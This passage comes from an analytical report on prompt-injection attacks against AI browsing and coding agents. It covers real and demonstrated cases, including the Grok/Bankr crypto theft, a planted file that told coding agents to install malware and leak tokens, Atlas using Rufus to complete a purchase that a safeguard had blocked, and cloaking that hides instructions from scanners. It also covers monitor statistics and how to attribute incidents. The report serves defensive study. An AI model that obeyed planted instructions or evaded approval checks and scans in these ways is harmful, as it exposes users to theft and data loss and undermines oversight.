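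The criminal group TeamPCP targets AI tools that programmers use. It altered the descriptions of open-source software packages so that AI assistants would recommend malicious ones, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*. ynet's *גוגל* adds that the group put text in its malware to make AI security scanners refuse to examine the code. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers who tried to move from compromised AI software into the wider network to install ransomware or extort the victim.

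Some research demonstrations work on more than one product. LayerX's puzzle page worked on six. Zenity found that a website could fill a browser's history with embarrassing addresses the user had never chosen to visit, and that the AI would then include them in a summary of the history. SC Media reports that all five products were susceptible.

Some demonstrations also rely mainly on ordinary software flaws. In November 2026, researchers at NebuSec used a crafted web page to extract private conversations and stored memories from Meta's assistant Muse, according to TechRadar's *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats*. The attack began when Muse exported the page as a document, which let the researchers run their own code. Meta fixed the flaws before NebuSec published, and there were no reports of anyone abusing them.

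### Live attacks that AI systems obeyed

Since August 2026, there seem to have been no confirmed public reports of a consumer's browsing agent following a planted instruction and causing someone to lose data or money. The closest case involves coding agents. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reports that Forever Security found a file in a customer's Downloads folder that looked like engineering notes. It contained instructions for any coding agent that read it to install malware and send out session tokens, the data that keeps a user logged in.

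Forever Security says it stopped the attack before it did meaningful damage. In the company's tests, both OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code followed the instructions in the file, but it is unclear from TechRadar's account how far the customer's agent had got. The researchers suspect that a compromised website dropped the file through the browser, but they couldn't confirm this. The case is good evidence that an instruction was planted on a real person's machine, but weaker evidence that the agent there followed it.

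A theft in May 2026 comes closer to establishing all four findings, though it didn't involve a browsing agent. The target was a cryptocurrency wallet linked to Grok, xAI's chatbot. Bankr, a service that carries out trades from plain-language requests, automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with its bot, and Grok's account had one. As The Insider's *Хакер похитил $200 тысяч в криптовалюте* describes it, the theft went as follows:

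1. The attacker posted a message to Grok in Morse code.
2. Grok decoded it and published the result, a transfer order that tagged Bankr's bot.
3. The bot treated Grok's reply as a command and sent 3 billion tokens, worth about $200,000, to the attacker's wallet.

A membership token in Grok's wallet gave it wider transfer rights. The Insider reports that the attacker found the token beforehand, while Attack of the Fanboy's *X user asked Grok to translate a Morse code message* reports that the attacker put it there. Bankr's developer said 80% of the money had been returned. An earlier version of the bot ignored Grok's replies to prevent such attacks, but the developers had not carried that protection over to the new version.

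The theft is easy to reconstruct because the posts and the transfer were public. A browsing agent does the same kind of work in private, so outsiders would have had much less evidence. The attacker also wrote to Grok directly rather than waiting for it to read a page on a user's behalf.

Later that month, an attacker got into 14 wallets belonging to Bankr customers, some of whom reported losing as much as $150,000. It isn't clear that an AI system's compliance caused these losses. The founder of the security firm SlowMist blamed prompt injection and the trust between Grok and Bankr's bot, according to Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026). But one victim saw no sign that anyone had logged into his account and suspected that the attacker had obtained his private keys in some other way. Bankr also told users to check their devices for malware.

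These cases complicate the comparison, because criminals have used prompt injection to steal money. The last row of the table still holds for instructions planted on web pages.

### Whether criminals have cheaper methods

Criminals may leave browsing agents alone because they earn more in other ways. Google found that attackers who automate their work with AI still mostly use stolen passwords and unpatched software, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). These methods pay well. In one case from the second quarter of 2026, an attacker used an AI coding chatbot to plan, build and run a campaign that stole thousands of credentials in under six hours (Help Net Security, *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks*, 2026).

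Criminals can also still profit from interest in AI agents by deceiving people, without having to manipulate an agent. *Fake AI trading agent steals crypto wallet passwords* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes criminals who offer a fake AI agent that installs malware. The malware replaces the victim's cryptocurrency wallets with copies that send the passwords to the attackers.

Phishing is even more attractive to criminals because few people have browsing agents. If a criminal sends 100,000 emails, one recipient in 500 has an agent that reads them, and a planted instruction works on 2% of those agents, the criminal gets four victims. An ordinary phishing message that fools one person in 1,000 would get 100 victims from the same mailing. These numbers are invented, but phishing will get more victims with any similar numbers as long as few recipients have an agent.

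Some agents may fall for scams built for humans. *駭客瞄準AI代理部署隱藏指令 自主AI信任危機浮現* (林, 2026) reports that in a 2025 test by the security company Guardio, an agent visited a suspicious-looking copy of Walmart's shop and tried to complete a purchase. A criminal who already runs a fake shop may therefore deceive some customers' agents without extra effort.

This explanation also fits the more careful live attacks, such as those on automated ad checkers and code scanners. These tools have no human to phish, so a criminal has to deceive the software to get past them.

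The main counterargument is that adding a hidden paragraph to a phishing email also costs almost nothing, so even a small chance of success could justify it. The campaign that Barracuda found suggests that some criminals have realized this. If cost were the only consideration, such additions should be common, but nobody has published figures showing whether they are.

The explanation would look wrong if browsing agents became common but theft attempts stayed rare. If one in four recipients used an agent, the hypothetical mailing above would produce 500 victims through injection, five times as many as through phishing.

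### Whether the attacks fail too often

Attackers may also have tried browsing agents and found them unreliable. OpenAI says its model refuses in most of the attacks the company knows of, and the models in the academic scan's summary test followed very few planted instructions. Zenity's researchers couldn't get Gemini in Chrome to interfere with local files, and had trouble getting it to open a malicious address. They used Atlas to put a tablet in a user's Amazon cart, but OpenAI's safeguards stopped the agent from buying it.

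Attacks with more steps are less likely to succeed. If a theft takes five steps and each works 80% of the time, independently of the others, the whole attack works only about 33% of the time. An attacker who just wants the agent to output nonsense needs only one step, which may partly explain why planted instructions are so simple.

But researchers keep finding ways to attack AI agents, and criminals could hire people with the same skills. Zenity found more than 20 flaws in products from five companies, according to The Indian Express' *Could hackers use AI agents to spam your WhatsApp contacts?*. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI agent security* that four teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July.

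An attack can be profitable even if it rarely succeeds. Suppose a malicious page costs $50 to set up and each success brings in $200. If 1,000 agents read the page, the attacker breaks even when one attempt in 4,000 works, but if only two agents read it, one in eight has to work. An attacker with an ordinary web page may therefore be limited more by how few agents visit it than by how well they resist the attack.

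A published attack that keeps working for months without criminals copying it would count against this explanation. LayerX's puzzle page comes close, since LayerX listed it as fixed in only one of the six products and no criminal use of the technique seems to be publicly known. This is only mild evidence, because the attack depends on an unusual request and the companies may have fixed it in more products since then.

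### Whether capable attacks exist out of sight

Better attacks may exist in places the web scans didn't cover, such as email and customers' computers, where Barracuda and Forever Security found their examples. An attacker with a working method also has good reason to use it sparingly, so that the developer doesn't notice and fix the weakness.

This explanation is less convincing for large-scale theft. Many people would have noticed missing money or strange messages in their sent mail, and at least some would have blamed the agent. Developers would also have had many chances to notice a pattern in their records.

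The criminals' tools that investigators sometimes find also offer a little evidence. In 2026, Google found two exposed servers on which attackers kept automated AI systems. One system organized more than 23,800 stolen secrets, and the other looked for flaws in popular web applications and attacked them. Help Net Security's descriptions of the servers mention no tools for hijacking browsing agents. However, two servers are a tiny sample, and Google found them because their operators were careless.

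A large search of email and social media would be a better test, provided it didn't rely on well-known phrases. If mail providers examined messages that AI assistants had read and found only promotion and jokes, hidden attacks would become a much less plausible explanation. A few logs seized from a criminal who had been hijacking browsing agents would make that explanation more plausible.

### Whether the gap is closing

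The three explanations can all be partly true, but cheaper methods and the small number of agents seem to explain the most. If so, live attacks should become more like the demonstrations as more people use agents and give them access to money. In April 2026, Google predicted that attacks would grow because capable AI systems are more valuable targets and attackers' own use of AI agents is making attacks cheaper.

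Automation has advanced quickly since then. In September, Google said it had not yet seen criminals deploy fully autonomous attacks. By November, it had found a system that compared web applications before and after a repair, identified the flaw, then wrote and ran an attack without human involvement. Google says the price of the best models and computing power is one of the main obstacles for attackers, but some avoid paying by stealing access. In several cases, the victims' bills passed $100,000 in a single day, according to Help Net Security.

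But cheaper automation also lowers the cost of phishing, stealing passwords and exploiting unpatched software, and attackers have so far mostly used it for these. Prompt injection becomes more attractive only if its cost falls faster than theirs, or if there is more to gain from it. Criminals could train a model to write planted instructions, as OpenAI did to test Atlas, but there is no public sign that they have.

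Automation could also produce many attacks that don't work. After developers repaired two flaws in the programming language PHP in October, hundreds of supposed exploits that did nothing appeared online, and security researchers had to check each one. If the same happens with planted instructions, the number of them on the web could rise sharply while the danger to users barely changes.

Agents' access to money may matter more. Banyan Hill's *AI Agents Are Acting on Their Own*, an article from an investment newsletter, reports that Morgan Stanley has begun to block outside AI agents and that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi are restricting them. Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, called such access "just too risky for clients and for JPMorgan" in October. The banks' decisions suggest that customers already want agents to use their accounts. These restrictions could also slow the threat's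 growth if the banks can recognize the agents.

Developers limit the risk by requiring the user's approval for some actions. Bankr's bot had no such step in the theft from Grok's wallet, so it moved the money as soon as it read the order.

Requiring approval in one agent may not prevent an action if that agent can ask another to take it. After OpenAI's safeguards stopped Atlas from buying the tablet, Zenity's researchers had Atlas ask Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to complete the purchase. Rufus did, and Gulf News reports that the researchers didn't have to manipulate it.

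## Why live injection is hard to measure and to attribute

Only the live attacks that somebody has found can be compared with demonstrations, and nobody knows how many others there are. The scans missed many of the places agents read from. Several companies each hold part of the evidence that would connect a planted instruction to an agent's action, and they may delete it within weeks.

### Where the scans couldn't look

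A browsing agent with its user's logins can read mailboxes, shared documents and company intranets, none of which are in Common Crawl. Whether a crawler can collect a paywalled article depends partly on how the site enforces its paywall. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *How AI Browsers Sneak Past Blockers and Paywalls*, MIT Technology Review sends the whole article to the browser and covers it with a pop-up, and agents such as Atlas and Comet can read the text underneath. The Wall Street Journal sends the full text only after checking the reader's login. A crawler could collect the MIT Technology Review article if the site let it in, but it would need a subscription to read the Journal's.

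Email and shared documents are probably the biggest gap in measurement, since an attacker can send either to a chosen person. EchoLeak and the phishing campaign that Barracuda found both used email.

The scans have gaps on public pages too, because both searched only the text that a server sends. An instruction inside an image could reach an agent that works from screenshots, but a text search can't find it. A text search also misses text that a script adds after the page loads, a method Unit 42 has seen on live sites. Google describes the archive it searched as covering the English-speaking web. That could matter a good deal, since Zenity's researchers avoided English to get past Atlas's safeguards.

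Nobody knows how far the true rate is above 8 pages per million, because nobody has measured what share of planted instructions the phrase lists catch. To measure it, somebody would have to read a random sample of pages without using the lists. At 8 per million, they would find one planted instruction in about 125,000 pages, which would take a person reading 1,000 pages a day about four months. Even if the lists missed nine out of ten, each find would take about 12,500 pages. A language model could do the reading, but on GitHub most of the items that two models labeled as attacks turned out to be something else.

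### Cloaking

Cloaking, or serving different visitors different versions of a page, is older than AI agents. Websites have long used it to show search engines a page written to rank well, and phishing sites use it to show security companies a harmless page (Zychlinski, 2025, *A Whole New World*).

When a visitor requests a page, the server can use the visitor's IP address and user-agent string to choose which version to send. A script on the page can then check details such as fonts and screen size, and track how the visitor types and scrolls.

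In October 2025, the security company SPLX published *OpenAI’s new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack*, which describes a test of cloaking on a website built for an invented designer. People saw an ordinary portfolio, while AI visitors received a page that described her as a saboteur with a record of failed projects. Atlas repeated the false description. One of SPLX's researchers told CyberScoop that it is "very easy to serve different content based on the header".

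In a second test, SPLX asked Atlas to score five invented job candidates from their online résumés. One candidate's site served an inflated résumé to AI visitors, and she came first with 88 points out of 100. When the researchers gave the same model the résumés that people would see, she came last with 26. They supplied these as downloaded files, so both the delivery method and the content of her résumé had changed. But the other four candidates got the same scores both times, so the inflated résumé almost certainly caused the gap.

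In both tests, Atlas did what its user asked and gave a bad answer because the page contained false information. The tests are good evidence that cloaking can control what Atlas reads, but neither included a planted instruction, so they don't show whether Atlas would obey one on a cloaked page.

Zychlinski set up a server that gave AI visitors a page asking them to prove their identity with a secret stored on the user's computer. He tested this on the programming tool Cursor with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and all three complied. He doesn't say how many times he ran each one, and a coding agent has easier access to such secrets than most browsing agents do.

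SPLX says its server recognized AI visitors by the user-agent string alone. This is a little surprising for Atlas, since agents that run on the user's computer usually send the same string as an ordinary browser. But SPLX mentions that Atlas read the résumés in a "retrieval mode", so OpenAI's servers may have fetched the pages with a string that identified them. If so, this method might not detect Atlas when it opens pages in its own window.

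A site could still recognize such an agent by its behavior. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) ran seven browsing agents about 1,000 times each on a test website and had 56 students do the same tasks. The agents often couldn't be told apart by the technical details of their browsers, but Atlas and Comet pasted text into forms instead of typing it, and all the agents scrolled in jumps. A classifier based on such behavior was almost always right, while Cloudflare's bot detection caught only one of the seven agents. The classifier would probably do worse on agents it had never seen, or on a more varied group of people than students at one university. A site also has to wait for the agent to act before it can recognize it, so it would have to plant the instruction on a later page or add it partway through the visit.

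A site can evade the scans by recognizing crawlers, many of which identify themselves, and serving the planted text to everyone else, so it doesn't need to recognize agents. Human visitors won't notice the text if it is invisible.

Nobody has published a count of live pages that hide instructions from automated visitors. Khodayari and colleagues found a possible sign of this cloaking in January 2026, when 1,583 instructions had disappeared from pages they revisited with an automated browser. The sites could have removed the text or hidden it from automated visitors, so the researchers reopened pages in an ordinary browser window and checked by hand. This check couldn't reveal much about cloaking in general, because the automated visitors of Common Crawl, Censys or Shodan had already received the instructions on these pages. The pages were therefore among the least likely to hide text from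 such visitors.

A better search would request each page twice, once as a known crawler and once as a browsing agent, and compare the results. Many pages change between visits for harmless reasons, such as new advertisements, so researchers would need to look for instructions that appear in only one version. Google runs both a search crawler and a browsing agent, so it is well placed to try this.

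### One obeyed instruction per 8 million page reads

Multiplying two figures from the academic scan gives a rough estimate of how often agents obey planted instructions. About 8 pages per million contained one, and the models followed it in about 1.6% of test runs:

0.000008 × 0.016 ≈ 0.00000013

That is about one obeyed instruction per 8 million page reads. If people's agents read 100 million pages a day, they would obey about 12 planted instructions daily, most of which would only spoil an answer. Only 13 of the 15,387 instances were attempts to obtain data. If models followed those as often as the rest, agents would obey about one per 9 billion page reads.

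The estimate depends on several assumptions, none of which is quite true:

- Agents read pages at random. In fact they visit popular pages far more often, and a scan counts each page once however many visitors it has. One planted review on a best-selling product would barely change the rate per million pages, although thousands of agents might read it.
- Writing a summary is a fair substitute for taking actions. A browsing agent has extra checks that may stop a bad action, but an agent in the middle of a form may also be more used to following instructions on the page. The researchers say the real rate could differ in either direction.
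- Every distinct instruction matters equally. The template that asks for random numbers was on 23% of the affected pages but may have supplied as few as one of the 100 instructions in the test. If models always ignored that template and followed the others at the average rate, the estimate would be about 30% too high.
- The scan found every planted instruction, which it certainly didn't.

The result also depends on the figures used. Leaving out headers and using the 1.1% rate for page snapshots gives one obeyed instruction per 16 million reads. Using the 8% rate for small models on plain text gives one per 1.6 million. The estimate is therefore accurate to little better than an order of magnitude, and it applies only to untargeted instructions on public pages.

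The public rate does not capture the risk from a page or message aimed at chosen victims. Suppose an attacker sends a calendar invitation to 200 employees of a company whose agents manage their calendars. Nearly all of those agents will read the invitation, and if the text works 5% of the time, about ten of them will obey it. Each employee's risk is about one in 20, but the public rate does not change because the invitation never enters an archive.

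### When a developer finds no cases

A developer could avoid these assumptions by checking what its own agents did. But even if it fully checked one million sessions (each being one task for one user) and found none in which the agent complied with an injection, the true rate could still be above zero.

If each session independently has a probability *p* of compliance, the chance of seeing no cases in *n* sessions is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For small *p* this is close to e^(−*np*), which falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. If the developer sees no cases, it can therefore be 95% confident that *p* is below about 3/*n*. For one million sessions, the limit is 3 per million, so a product with 10 million sessions a day could still have up to 30 cases a day.

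The limit rises if the monitor misses cases. If it detects half of them, its chance of finding one in any session is *p*/2, so the limit doubles to 6/*n*.

| Share of cases the monitor catches | Highest rate consistent with finding none in a million sessions | Cases a day at 10 million sessions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3 per million | 30 |
| Half | 6 per million | 60 |
| One in ten | 30 per million | 300 |

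Developers can't be sure which row applies to them. They can test a monitor on attacks they know about, but it will probably do better on those than on new ones. If the monitor can't detect some new kind of attack at all, a million sessions without an alarm put no upper limit on how often that kind occurs.

The calculation also assumes that cases are spread evenly over time, while real ones probably come in bursts. One malicious page might trick hundreds of agents in an afternoon and then disappear. A random sample of sessions from March could easily miss that attack, and it wouldn't help estimate the risk from a campaign that began in April.

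Finding no obeyed instructions in a million sessions would not contradict the estimate from the scan. If an average session involves ten pages, a million sessions involve 10 million page reads, and the expected number of obeyed instructions is 1.25. A perfect check would find none about 29% of the time, and a monitor that caught half would find none about 54% of the time. If a product handles 10 million sessions a day, its developer would need to fully check 30 million sessions, or three days of all its traffic, without finding a case to show that the agent obeys such instructions less than once a day.

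The lack of confirmed public reports is weaker evidence than any of this, because nobody knows how many sessions anyone has checked.

### Who wrote the text and why

Anyone who finds a suspicious case still has to work out who wrote the planted text, what the writer wanted, and whether the text caused the agent's action.

Suppose investigators find hidden instructions on the shop's page about the kettle. At least five kinds of people could have written them, and different records would identify each:

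- The shop's owner can write anywhere on the page, and the site's editing history may show who made the change. The owner may also have installed a marketing tool without knowing what text it adds.
- A customer can write in a review, and the shop has a record of the account that posted it.
- An advertiser can put text in an ad. Visitors may see different ads, so investigators would need the advertising company's record of what it served on that visit.
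- A researcher may have planted the text as a test, in any of these ways, and may say so if asked.
- An intruder who has broken into the site can write anywhere the owner can. Only login records or changes to files might reveal the break-in.

Khodayari and colleagues classified 80.6% of the instances in Common Crawl as first-party content, but they had no separate category for text added by intruders. Most of those instances probably do come from the site owners, since few attackers would break into a website to ask for random numbers. An instruction to make a payment would be more suspicious in the same position.

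Why someone planted an instruction is often harder to establish than who planted it. Unit 42's own article about planted instructions opens with an instruction for AI agents to treat the article as educational and not to follow the malicious links it lists. The purpose is obviously protective, but the instruction could also stop an agent whose user had asked it to investigate those links. If the same instruction appeared on an anonymous page with a list of links, a reader might reasonably suspect that the author was hiding something.

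Evidence from outside the text is usually more informative. Investigators could check whether the address meant to receive stolen data works, whether anyone has used the data, and whether the author kept changing the wording until an agent obeyed. Cloaking is an ambiguous clue, because a site that serves a harmless page only to security companies' crawlers is probably hiding something, but one that gives AI scrapers different text may just be protecting its articles.

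### Whether the text caused the action

An agent may read a planted instruction and then take the instructed action for some other reason. *AgentSentry* (2026) points out that the same action can be a legitimate next step in the user's task or the result of outside text, so examining the text can't show which it was. *AttriGuard* (2026) counts an action as driven by outside content if producing it required more influence from that content than the user's request justifies.

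The natural test is to repeat the task without the planted text. *CausalArmor* (2026) expresses the comparison as a difference between two logarithms:

effect = log P(action, given everything the model read) − log P(action, given the same material without the text)

Suppose investigators repeat a shopping task 100 times with the planted text and 100 times without it. If the agent forwards the user's bank message equally often in both sets of runs, the text had no effect. If it forwards the message in 30 of the runs with the text and in none of the others, the text clearly caused the forwarding.

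Now suppose the text only praises one kettle, and the agent buys that kettle in 60 of 100 runs with the text and 50 of 100 without it. The effect, measured as the natural logarithm of the ratio, is about 0.18. A difference this small could easily be chance. Even if it is real, only about 10 of the 60 purchases resulted from the text, so a customer whose agent bought the kettle would probably have ended up with it anyway. Bad recommendations are therefore much harder to attribute than theft.

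One rerun is not enough, because a model's output varies. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) notes that models running on a provider's servers can vary even at the settings meant to make them consistent. Its method goes back to one step of a task, lets the model decide again and continue to the end, and repeats this many times to see how often the bad outcome still occurs.

Shah's example is a customer-support agent that reads an injected demand for a refund, looks up the order, decides to pay and then pays. The payment only carries out a decision the agent has already made, so Shah looks for the last step at which a new decision could still have prevented the outcome. It is much easier to have a language model read the record and pick the responsible step, but Shah cites a benchmark on which the best accuracy was only about 14%. He tested his own method on artificial cases with known answers,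 and it doesn't cover tools with real side effects, so it may not work as well on a live browsing session.

Removing only some of the text can also mislead investigators. Deleting any one of the 24 attempts in the military-glasses ad might change nothing, so an investigator who tested them one at a time could conclude that all 24 were harmless.

Rerunning a real browsing session is harder still. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) warns that a text record can't restore hidden settings, undo irreversible steps or return an outside service to its earlier state. For example, the kettle may have sold out and the bank's message may be gone. Investigators would need a saved copy of the whole environment, with a fake mailbox in place of the real one so that the agent didn't leak the message again.

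### The records and who keeps them

To show that a planted instruction caused an agent's action, investigators need five things:

| Evidence | What it can show | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| The page as the site served it on that visit | Whether the text was there | The site, if it keeps old versions, or the developer, if it saved what the agent received |
| The model's input | Whether the model read the text | Usually the developer |
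| The agent's actions | Whether it did what the text asked | The developer, and in part the user's browser and the sites where the agent acted |
| The user's request | Whether the user had asked for the action | The user and usually the developer |
| A rerun without the text | Whether the text made the difference | Nobody, until someone runs it on the same version of the model |

The developer is the only party that might have nearly all of this. The site's records are of limited use because a site often can't tell which AI system received its text. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026) used distinctive strings on test websites to trace which visitors supplied chatbots with the sites' content. Some chatbots got it through visitors with generic names, and Claude got it through Brave's search crawler. Public archives aren't a reliable substitute, because they might have saved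 the page on a different day or saved a cloaked version of it.

Outsiders can lack the information to explain a flaw even when it is public and has a CVE number, as with EchoLeak. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, tried to explain EchoLeak from the published information. They could not tell whether Microsoft's Copilot had failed to recognize the email's hidden commands as malicious, or had recognized them and complied anyway. They say investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the model's outputs and its written reasoning. The written reasoning is imperfect evidence, because it doesn't always match what led to the model's action.

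How long this evidence lasts depends on the developer. Ezell and colleagues reported in August 2025 that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which the companies store nothing unless the law requires it. The periods for a particular browsing agent may differ from these general policies.

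A user whose agent obeyed a planted instruction may not have broken any usage policy, so the 30-day default could well apply unless the developer flags the session. Reporting a problem quickly improves the user's chances, since OpenAI, for instance, can use the conversation's ID to find the matching logs. But if the user first notices a strange payment on a card statement five weeks later, the model's input may be gone, and the shop may have deleted the review too.
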